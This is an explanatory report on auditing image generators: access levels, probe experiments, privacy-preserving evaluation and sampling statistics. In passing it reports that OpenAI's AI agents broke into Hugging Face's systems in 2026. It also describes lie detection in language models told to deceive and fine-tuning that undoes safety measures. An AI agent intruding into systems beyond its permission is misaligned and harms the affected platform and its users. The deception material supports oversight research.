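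These ranges allow for chance in the sampling but not for errors in the small model. Those errors hardly matter for the lawyer, but for the scientist, the predicted and real scores differed by as much as 0.09 at one guidance scale, which is enough to change the result. The small model also saves less time than its speed suggests. Once trained, it needed 0.26 seconds per sample instead of 5.0, but for each prompt the researchers recorded 6,000 runs to build it and 1,600 more to check it at eight new guidance scales. Generating 1,000 pictures directly at each of those scales would have taken 8,000 runs, so the method is worthwhile only for an auditor who wants to test many more settings. The auditor still has to check that the company ran the model it was supposed to run.

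Seeds and settings reveal little about how a company built its model. Filter decisions are more sensitive, because a list of the prompts that got through would help anyone trying to evade the filter. Internal signals can reveal design secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work that used a language model's output probabilities to infer details of its architecture, and an image generator's noise predictions might carry a similar risk.

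### The weights

An auditor with white-box access can run the diffusion model without filters, at any setting, as often as their hardware allows. This access mainly strengthens claims that the model does not do something. The auditor can calculate which small changes to the input would bring the output closer to a forbidden image, instead of guessing at prompts. They can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning) to see how easily a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. The auditor can also use the weights to find evidence about whether a particular picture was in the training data.

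Such searches work especially well on systems that take images as input, because pixel values can change gradually. A text-to-image generator takes words, which can't. The auditor can instead search the lists of numbers that the text encoder produces, but there may be no prompt a person could type that would produce the numbers they find. A failure found this way shows what the model can draw, but not whether users could ever make it do so.

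The weights are the most dangerous thing for a company to lose, because a thief could run the model without safeguards and a competitor would have the product. If the company has already published the weights, auditors can examine them without its permission and without adding to this risk. But if the company also runs a hosted service with filters, an auditor who has only the weights may know less about what customers see than one who has only the website.

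### Training data, logs and internal tests

With outside-the-box access, an auditor can also support claims about what the developer trained the model on and whether it took proper care. An auditor with the complete training set can search it directly for a photographer's pictures. Internal test reports can establish what the developer knew before launch, and release records can help show which version was in use on a given day.

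Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only from a whistleblower in 2021. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify the formula or drop it. At an image company, the equivalent might be a filtering rule that removes too many pictures of some group from the training data.

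Records of the training data are weak evidence of how the finished system behaves. Developers can train very different models on the same data, as Cen and Alur point out, so an auditor can't tell from the training set alone how often a system will produce stereotyped pictures.

Giving an auditor access can expose highly sensitive information. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. Logs may contain users' prompts and photographs. An auditor who works for several companies could also unintentionally pass technical know-how from one to another.

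### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published in 2024, seems to contradict Cen and Alur's paper from the same year. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss rare failures, explain a system's decisions unreliably, and offer little help in repairing it. The results can also mislead, especially if the developer knows the tests in advance, so a weak audit may do harm by giving the public unwarranted trust in a system. The researchers also worry that black-box audits will become the norm by default. They note that Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better methods than "direct access to source code", such as input/output auditing.

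Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model, because that is what people use and evidence about anything else is indirect. This black-box access exposes little of the company's technology and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen, even before the model is released. The same test works on models of different designs, which is useful when a company won't disclose whether its image generator is a diffusion model. Tests are also easy to repeat on software, whereas managers in a hiring audit could misreport whom they would hire.

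To decide what further access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Let *g*(*f*) measure how far a system *f* exceeds a limit, so that the system complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If the limit is one forbidden image per 1,000 requests, *g*(*f*) is the system's true rate minus 0.001. The auditor can then start from either of two presumptions:

- Presumed compliant: *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The auditor bears the burden of proof, and the company gains by withholding evidence.
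- Presumed non-compliant: *g*(*f*) > 0 unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The company bears the burden, and gains by disclosing evidence.

Once the auditor has chosen the presumption, an acceptable error rate and some assumptions about the system, they can work out whether black-box evidence could ever be strong enough. If it couldn't, they have a specific reason to ask for more access.

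Cen and Alur accept that black-box access can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. But Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit is meant to be rigorous, while Cen and Alur think the question an audit is meant to answer should justify each increase in access. They also think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because auditors with many systems to check can't tailor a procedure to each one.

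They also differ on how far to trust black-box results. Cen and Alur write that these are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, although they later list manipulation as a problem for future work. That claim is too strong for a hosted image generator, because the company could apply stricter filters to an auditor's account without changing the model.

### How much extra access helps

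Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit improves with more access, which neither of those papers did. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters it had, as a measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind the answer, then the hidden layers, from the one nearest the output back towards the input. The researchers ran each combination 64 times. Where two combinations did equally well, an auditor could in principle trade one resource for another.

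| Audit task | Systems audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 | Queries and computing power |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models of 24–72 billion parameters | 100–3,000 per model | About 1,200–30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

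In the fairness task, the probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic data and tested the probe on 253 classifiers that were not used to train it. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the fairness gap is calculated from outputs, which the auditor can already see.

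In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers chose inputs that reversed the answer but left the model about equally confident. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only the answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the one nearest the input by 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the AUROC to about 0.69, which is far from reliable, although the average includes very small probes and very few queries. Beyond about 100 queries per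 model, more data made little difference.

The lie task used conversations in which a language model had either answered honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could only partly make up for missing access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. With the most access and data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the training data, and more access or data sometimes lowered the score on those lies. The benefit of access also depended on the model. From the text alone, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so an access rule based on one model might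 be wrong for another.

Many of these figures come from whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data. A real auditor wouldn't know which run that was and would probably do worse, though someone might design a better probe.

None of the tasks used an image generator, but the fairness result is the most likely to carry over to one. An auditor can measure the share of women among generated lawyers from the pictures alone, so getting a more precise figure requires more pictures and accurate labels, but not the model's weights. If a company refuses to share its model, the auditor could ask for a higher query limit instead.

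The manipulation result probably applies only partly to image generators. A classifier's yes or no contains almost no trace of the input behind it, but a picture contains a great deal of detail, which *FARE* relies on. An auditor with only black-box access to an image generator may therefore still be able to infer something about the input. But prompt rewriting also changes the input, as the dishonest developer secretly did, even though it is done openly. An auditor who can't see the rewritten prompt has to infer it from clues in the image, such as a koala that the original prompt didn't mention.

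Lie detection has no close equivalent for image generators, because they don't make statements that could be lies. But the poor results on new kinds of lie suggest that a detector trained on a generator's internal signals for one kind of forbidden image may miss others. The experiments did not vary access to training data, logs or documents, so they give no reason to think that extra queries could replace that access.

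### Access without handing over the model

A developer can protect its model by having auditors work on its premises. Casper and colleagues suggest using secure rooms there, and compare the arrangement to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as escorts, temporary accounts and records of every file opened. Confidentiality contracts can cover what auditors remember. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

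An audit can be limited even when it takes place at the company's offices. In 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

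The alternative is structured access, in which the auditor works remotely through a controlled interface. Ideally they could run any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them. This is hard to design, because some calculations would let an auditor reconstruct the weights from the results. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes another arrangement, developed by a non-profit that builds privacy software:

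1. The company gives the auditor fake versions of its model and data.
2. The auditor writes a program that works on the fakes.
3. The company reviews the program and, if it approves, runs it on the real material.
4. The auditor receives the answer and nothing else.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to study data from the video platform Dailymotion. An auditor of an image generator could use such a tool to count how many training captions name a certain photographer, or how many user requests a filter blocked last month, without reading any of them. But the company can refuse an awkward question, and even if it agrees to answer, it learns what the auditor is looking for.

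Auditors also have information to protect, especially unpublished test prompts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore argues that access arrangements have to protect both sides. One tool is a secure enclave, a chip that keeps data private even from the computer's owner and can prove which software it is running. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of this kind on a Google language model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google could not see their prompts or the responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic had used only public material. For an image generator, such an arrangement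 would stop the company from blocking just the prompts in the test, but would not by itself give the auditor a deeper view of the model.

All these arrangements still depend on what the company will agree to. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that these evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz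 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a larger jump or when the release decision depends on the results. They had dangerous capabilities in mind, such as help with cyberattacks. Their scale fits image generators less well, because a small change to a filter or an editing tool could let users undress people in photographs even if the model's ability stayed the same.

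## Measuring how often something appears in sampled images

The most common audit of an image generator needs only black-box access. The auditor chooses some prompts, generates many images from each, labels what the images show, and compares the share of images with each label to a reference. Researchers often use this method to look for social bias, for example by counting how many generated CEOs look like women, but an auditor could also use it to count weapons or brand logos. The calculation is easy, but the auditor has to make a choice at each step, and different reasonable choices can lead to opposite findings.

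### How precise the share is

Suppose an auditor generates 1,000 images of "a CEO" and a labelling program marks 120 of them as women. The observed share *p* is 12%. If the *n* images are independent of one another, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives 12% plus or minus 2 points. (The formula is no use for very rare failures, because a count of zero gives a margin of zero.)

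The images are usually not independent, because an auditor who wants to know about CEOs in general will use several wordings, and images from the same wording tend to be alike. The within-prompt correlation ρ measures how alike they are. It is 0 if the wording makes no difference, and 1 if all the images from a prompt get the same label. With *m* images per prompt, the sample is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent images:

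effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 20 prompts, 50 images from each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 images give about as much information as 170 independent images, and the margin of error grows to about 5 points. Generating more images from the same prompts would hardly help, since 20 prompts can never give more information than 20 / 0.1 = 200 independent images. Using more prompts would help a lot, since five images from each of 200 prompts, still 1,000 in total, would be equivalent to about 710 independent images, with a margin of 2.4 points.

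The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. Balestrio (2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*) asked two commercial systems for photorealistic pictures of a person, using four wordings that most people would treat as interchangeable. Each system produced 400 images per wording, and a program labelled them. The table shows the percentage the program labelled as men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
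|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

For GPT Image 1.5, the within-prompt correlation is about 0.45. Treating its 1,600 images as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 points around the overall 70.6%. But if the four wordings are meant to represent all the neutral ways of asking for a person, the images provide only as much information as about nine independent ones, and the margin is at least 30 points. The result for each wording is still reliable, because chance could not plausibly produce both 99.2% and 27.5% from samples of 400.

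An auditor should say whether a finding applies to particular prompts or to a wider family of them. For a claim about what users normally see, the best prompts would be a random sample from the company's logs, but an auditor with black-box access can't get one.

Testing many things at once makes false positives more likely. An auditor who checks 100 occupations at 95% confidence should expect about five to look biased by chance, even if none is. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each occupation.

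### Wording, seeds and guidance scale

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tried five wordings for each of 20 occupations on four versions of Stable Diffusion, with 20 images per wording. For each occupation, they calculated the standard deviation of the share of men across the wordings. This averaged 9.6 percentage points for the oldest version and 13.3 for the newest, and they conclude that sensitivity to wording has grown. Some of that variation is chance. With 20 images per wording and a true share of one half, the standard deviation would be about 11 percentage points even if the wording had no effect. Chance variation is greatest near one half, and the newest version's shares were closer to one half for some occupations, such as teachers and social workers.

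Gupta and Brown give a margin of error of about 10 points for each occupation, assuming the 100 images for that occupation are independent. If images from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 17 points. Their largest findings would still hold. For example, the four versions drew scientists as men 82% to 99% of the time, while 52% of US scientists are men.

They also used the same 20 seeds for every prompt. Reusing seeds is a good way to test the effect of a change in wording, because the starting noise stays the same. It is less good for estimating an overall share, because an unusual set of seeds would affect every result. An auditor estimating a share should draw new seeds at random. Balestrio left the seeds to the companies' default settings, as an ordinary user would.

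The guidance scale can change who appears in the images as well as how varied they are. Guidance favours images that fit the prompt strongly, so if a model has learned that CEOs are usually men, a higher scale may produce more men. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at the chosen scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

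They call the first part guidance bias and the second model bias. Suppose the target is 50% women, and a generator produces 40% at the reference scale and 25% at the scale a product uses. The model bias is −10 points and the guidance bias is −15, so an audit at the reference scale would miss more than half of the total bias. Kim and colleagues found that group shares shifted as they changed the scale in FLUX.2, a recent open-weight model, and in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to be fair at one scale.

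An auditor also has to report which guidance formula they used. The ordinary prediction corresponds to a guidance scale of 0 in Ho and Salimans's version and 1 in the version Kim and colleagues use.

### Labelling people by appearance

A generated person has no gender or ethnicity, so a "correct" label can only mean the one that human viewers would give. Labelling programs make mistakes, and a small error rate can badly distort the count of a small group. If *a* is the share of women the program labels correctly and *b* is the share of men it labels correctly, then

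observed share = true share × *a* + (1 − true share) × (1 − *b*)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − (1 − *b*)) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

If the program is right 95% of the time for both groups, the corrected share of women among the CEOs is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 7.8%. That means about 78 of the 1,000 images show women. The program labels 74 of them correctly and mislabels 46 men as women. The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.90, so the result is 7.8% plus or minus about 5.4 points.

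The corrected figure depends heavily on the labelling program's accuracy. It would be 5.8% if the program were right 93% of the time and 9.6% if it were right 97% of the time. At 88%, mislabelled men could account for all 120 images labelled as women. Gupta and Brown checked their program, DeepFace, on 50 images, and one of them agreed with its labels on 48. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 99%. That uncertainty would be a serious problem for a claim about a group that appears in one image in ten, but it hardly threatens their main result, that 76.4% of all the images showed men. If the program mislabels men and women at equal rates, its errors move the measured share towards one half, so the real skew would be larger.

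In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested a correction based on the same equation. They paid people to label thousands of generated faces and compared these labels with those of labelling programs. A program with about 97% accuracy misjudged the gender share in one generator's images by 5% of its true value, and the correction reduced the error to 0.6%. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, smaller than the measurement error Teo and colleagues found.

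The correction works only if the auditor knows the program's accuracy on the images being audited. A program that does well on photographs may do worse on generated pictures, and it may recognise one group better than another. An auditor should check a few hundred of the generated images by hand and calculate the accuracy for each group separately. Averages can also hide other errors. Balestrio measured skin tone from the colour of the pixels, and noticed that the generators often gave women blush and warm make-up, which made the measured skin tone darker.

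### What to compare the share with

An auditor can call the corrected figure of 7.8% women biased only by comparing it with a reference value. In the US labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use, 31% of chief executives are women. The generated share is well below both 31% and one half, so either reference leads to the same conclusion here.

Whether an image generator shows too many or too few women can depend on the reference used. Women appeared in 65% of the pictures of nurses that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated. That is 15 percentage points above an equal share but 22 points below the share of US nurses who are women, which is 87%. A developer who reduced one gap would widen the other. Statistics can't settle which reference is right. Equal shares make sense if the standard is that pictures shouldn't suggest a job belongs to one gender, and workforce figures make sense if the standard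 is that pictures shouldn't exaggerate existing differences. An auditor should choose the reference before seeing the results.

Auditors who compare images with workforce statistics also have to choose the right occupation and country. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% women in the US) or a housekeeping cleaner (89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. *BAFIS* (2026) compared several generators' responses to German prompts with German labour statistics and, unlike earlier work with US figures, did not find that the generators increased existing gender differences. Its English prompts produced more gender bias than its German ones.

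An auditor can also report the shares without comparing them to a reference, or compare one generator with another. This avoids the argument over what is fair, but it only describes or ranks the generators and doesn't set a standard that a company could fail to meet.

### Two studies from 2023

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to measure bias without labelling the people in the images. They generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined words for gender and ethnicity, such as a Black woman or a white non-binary person at work. Software sorted these images into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then generated portraits for 146 professions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2, and assigned each portrait to a cluster. Over 40% of the portraits fell into a single cluster, whose original images came mostly from prompts for white men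 or for people of unspecified gender.

To compare the generators with the US workforce, they divided the professions into fifths by the percentage of workers who are women. The table shows what percentage of the portraits fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

| Professions, by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
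| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matched the workforce in professions with the smallest and largest shares of women, but showed too few women in the more mixed professions. DALL·E 2 showed too few women throughout. Black workers' share of DALL·E 2's images stayed between about 3% and 5% in every fifth of the professions, although their share of the workforce rose from 4.7% to 22.1%.

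Using clusters avoids forcing each face into a category, but it makes the comparison with the workforce less exact, because a cluster associated with "woman" leaves out some women and includes some people who aren't women. Luccioni and colleagues give margins of error of less than 1 point, but they used one wording for every profession, so the margins don't account for the effect of other wordings. They also could not tell whether OpenAI was adding words to the prompts they sent to DALL·E 2.

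The HEIM benchmark, introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), is broader but less detailed. It tested 26 models on 12 aspects, including image quality, reasoning, bias and toxicity, with 62 sets of prompts and 25 measures. To measure gender bias, it used CLIP to label the people in the images. The results are win rates, the probability that a model scores better than another chosen at random. minDALL-E had a win rate of 100% on gender bias and 15% on matching the prompt, while DALL·E 2 had 10% and 97%. A company that picked a model for its bias score alone could therefore end up with one that follows prompts less closely than most.

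A win rate doesn't show how large the bias is, because the best of 26 badly skewed models would still score 1.00. Lee and colleagues compared some of their automated measures with human ratings and found correlations of only 0.39 to 0.59. They did not include a human measure of gender bias, so the effect of CLIP's mistakes on the gender bias ranking is unknown.

### Whether newer generators are less biased

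Gupta and Brown's results show that whether image generators seem to have improved can depend on the reference. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the average shortfall of women compared with the US workforce fell from 27.1 to 20.4 points, but the average distance from equal shares barely changed, going from 28.9 to 29.1 points. SDXL, the version in between, was the worst on both measures. All three are older open-weight models. Gupta and Brown also tested a newer commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-image-1, but generated only 20 images for each of five occupations, so the margins of error are about 20 points.

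The result can also depend on who or what rates the images. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied whether generators make people more attractive than they are in photographs. They generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, using prompts that never mentioned looks. When programs trained to predict attractiveness ratings scored the faces, the gap between generated and photographed faces shrank. For Midjourney, it fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. An auditor using only these programs would have reported progress, but when 550 US adults rated some of the same images on a seven-point scale, Midjourney's gap rose from 0.97 to 1.62 points. Alvero and colleagues rely on the human ratings for claims about how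 attractive people find the faces, which seems right, although those ratings cover only 1,374 images and come from one country.

They also found that the programs gave faces from "White" prompts higher scores than faces from "Black" prompts. The programs might be biased towards white faces, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. The gaps on the three programs were 0.23, 0.38 and 0.03 standard deviations for the photographs, and 0.61, 0.74 and 0.17 for the generated faces. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the generators, unless the programs treat generated faces differently from photographs. Other auditors could use the same check if they suspect their labelling program is biased.

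These studies and Balestrio's results give little reason to assume that a newer product is fair. For both systems Balestrio tested, the program labelled at least 95% of the generated people as white, but one system defaulted to men and the other to women.

### Connecting a measure to a use and a harm

A skewed share may matter a great deal in a police sketch but very little in a fantasy game. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting template, the THUMB card, that requires auditors to state why a measure is relevant. Each card describes the context in which people use the generator, how gender bias could appear there, an example, the harms that might follow, and the measures the auditor will use to look for them.

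They distinguish five harms:

- Representational: one group rarely appears.
- Stereotyping: the images tie a gender to particular roles or traits.
- Dignitary: the images demean or sexualise people.
- Quality of service: the generator follows instructions less well for one group.
- Downstream: the images influence decisions or beliefs about who belongs in a role.

The measures fall into three categories. Some label the gender of the people shown and count them, some compare images by how similar their representations are in a neural network, and some test what happens when people or other software use the images. Luna and colleagues catalogue 38 methods from recent research, and 28 of them label gender. Counting suits the first harm but can miss others. For example, a health campaign might ask for a woman doctor and get a woman who looks like a nurse, and an auditor counting women would record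 that as a success.

The three example cards follow the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The card for police sketches, a high-risk use, calls for all three categories of measure, records of the settings and labelling methods, and repeated tests with different seeds and wordings. The card for public health and media images emphasizes repeatable tests and clear reporting more, and the card for classroom and creative images allows a lighter check.

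Evidence of downstream harm is the hardest to get because it requires an experiment on people. Alvero and colleagues ran one by asking 570 US adults to judge job applicants. Participants who first saw applicants with AI-generated faces, chosen for their high attractiveness ratings, rated later applicants with ordinary photographs as less hireable and less trustworthy. Seeing retouched photographs first did not have this effect.

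The cards would make it harder for a company to report whichever measure looks best. But the example cards include no pass marks, and Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in a complete audit.

### A pass mark across guidance scales

The method that Rahman and colleagues published in September 2026 does have a pass mark. Using the small model trained on the company's records, the auditor estimates the gap between the average masculinity score and 0.5 at each guidance scale, and takes the worst. The margin around this worst gap is

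margin = √(ln(2*K*/α) / (2*N*))

where *K* is the number of scales, *N* is the number of samples at each, and α is the accepted chance of error. Including *K* guards against the problem of testing many things at once. With eight scales, 1,000 samples at each and a 10% chance of error, the margin is 0.05. The auditor then compares the resulting range with a tolerance, here 0.10, and reaches one of three verdicts:

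- Supported: the whole range is within the tolerance.
- Violated: the whole range is above it.
- Inconclusive: the range includes values on both sides.

None of the lawyer, librarian and scientist prompts received a "supported" verdict, even on the version modified for fairness with Kim and colleagues' method. This is partly because the test is strict. With a margin of 0.05, a generator can pass only if its estimated worst gap is 0.05 or less. The modified version's gap for the scientist prompt was about 0.09, so the verdict was inconclusive, as it was for the standard version. The consequences of an inconclusive verdict depend on who bears the burden of proof.

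The auditor could narrow the range by drawing more samples from the small model, which takes little compute. If the estimate stayed the same, about 10,000 samples at each scale would change the standard version's verdict on the scientist to "violated". But the extra samples would repeat any error in the small model, so the verdict would look firmer without being more reliable. The score is also an average, so a generator could pass by generating only androgynous people, or equal numbers of very masculine and very feminine ones.

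The method depends heavily on the company's honesty. The auditor checks that the records match the agreed model, prompt, seeds and settings, and tests the small model on records not used to train it, but all of these records come from the company. If the company generated 5,000 images and submitted the 1,000 most balanced, or secretly added "diverse" to the prompt, the small model would learn the false pattern and still pass the test. The auditor could make selection harder by choosing the seeds, and could catch some substitutions by rerunning a few seeds on a copy of the model that the company does not control. Rahman and colleagues leave the auditor's independence outside the scope of their method.

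## Why a clean sample does not show that a failure is absent

An auditor may generate thousands of images and find no failures. The usual margin of error doesn't work for a count of zero, so statisticians use a different method to calculate how common failures could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose every image has the same chance *p* of showing the failure, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* images are clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

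(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three, and it works well for samples larger than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

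By this rule, 3,000 clean images are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A service that makes a million images a day could then produce 1,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean images, and even that may not be enough for the largest services. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that people make more than 3 billion images a week with its generators, and 1 in a million of those would be 3,000 a week. OpenAI reported 0.00% for extremism in Images 2.5, but a clean result on 39 prompts would be compatible with a failure rate of about 7% on prompts of that kind.

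The bound is a worst case, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends using prior knowledge of the risk. For an auditor with no such knowledge, two standard formulas give estimates of 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000 after 3,000 clean images. An auditor who knows how often the previous version failed can probably make a better estimate.

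The rule also requires independent images, but failures often cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave language models about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems. On one problem, about 82% of one model's failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. Suppose an image generator always fails on one prompt in 500 and never on the rest. An auditor who makes 50 images from each of 60 random prompts has an 89% chance of seeing no failures in the 3,000 images and wrongly concluding that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the auditor used 3,000 different random prompts, the chance of missing the failure would be under 1%.

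### Prompts the auditor did not try

Even a correctly calculated bound covers only the kind of prompts the auditor sampled, and users write other kinds. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) searched 1.8 million logged Stable Diffusion prompts for phrases linked to memorised training images and found 818 prompts that contained them. The researchers then tried 35 short prompts from this collection and a similar one for Midjourney, and 15 reproduced memorised images. The people who wrote these prompts were probably not trying to copy anything. A random sample of 3,000 prompts from the Stable Diffusion logs would include only one or two of the 818, and a list that an auditor made up might include none.

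People who want a forbidden image are a bigger problem because they don't sample at random. They learn from each attempt, so they may quickly find a failure that random prompts would produce once in a million images. Repeating a prompt also helps them. If a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a forbidden image, someone who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that many requests a language model usually refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest chance. An average over all prompts hides those few. If someone publishes a prompt that works, many others may copy it, and the failure rate will rise even though the system hasn't changed.

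Auditors can also search for failures, but the results don't give a failure rate. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 758 objects and other subjects with 437 attributes to make prompts, generated 25 images from each, and used an AI model to check whether the images matched. They found more than 247,000 combinations that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often got wrong, though the pictures were inaccurate rather than harmful. About 56% of the combinations they tried failed, but that figure depends on the search method as much as on the generator, because the search favoured likely failures and skipped longer versions of prompts that had already failed.

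### Mistakes by the detector

Nobody can look through millions of images by eye, so auditors use software to flag the bad ones. Suppose 1 image in 100,000 is bad. The detector flags 99% of bad images (its sensitivity) and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a sample of 10 million images:

- 100 images are bad, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 images are acceptable, and the detector flags about 10,000 of them.

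Only about 1% of the flagged images are truly bad. The total number of flags is almost useless here, because a perfect generator would also produce about 10,000, give or take 100 or so by chance. Someone has to review the flagged images, or a random sample of them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give the correction:

true rate = flagged rate × (share of flagged images that are bad) / sensitivity

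In the example, this is 0.00101 × 0.0098 / 0.99, which gives back 1 in 100,000.

A clean result is also weaker if the detector misses failures. If it catches only half of the bad images, 3,000 images without a flag are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 500, rather than 1 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they draw conclusions from a report of none.

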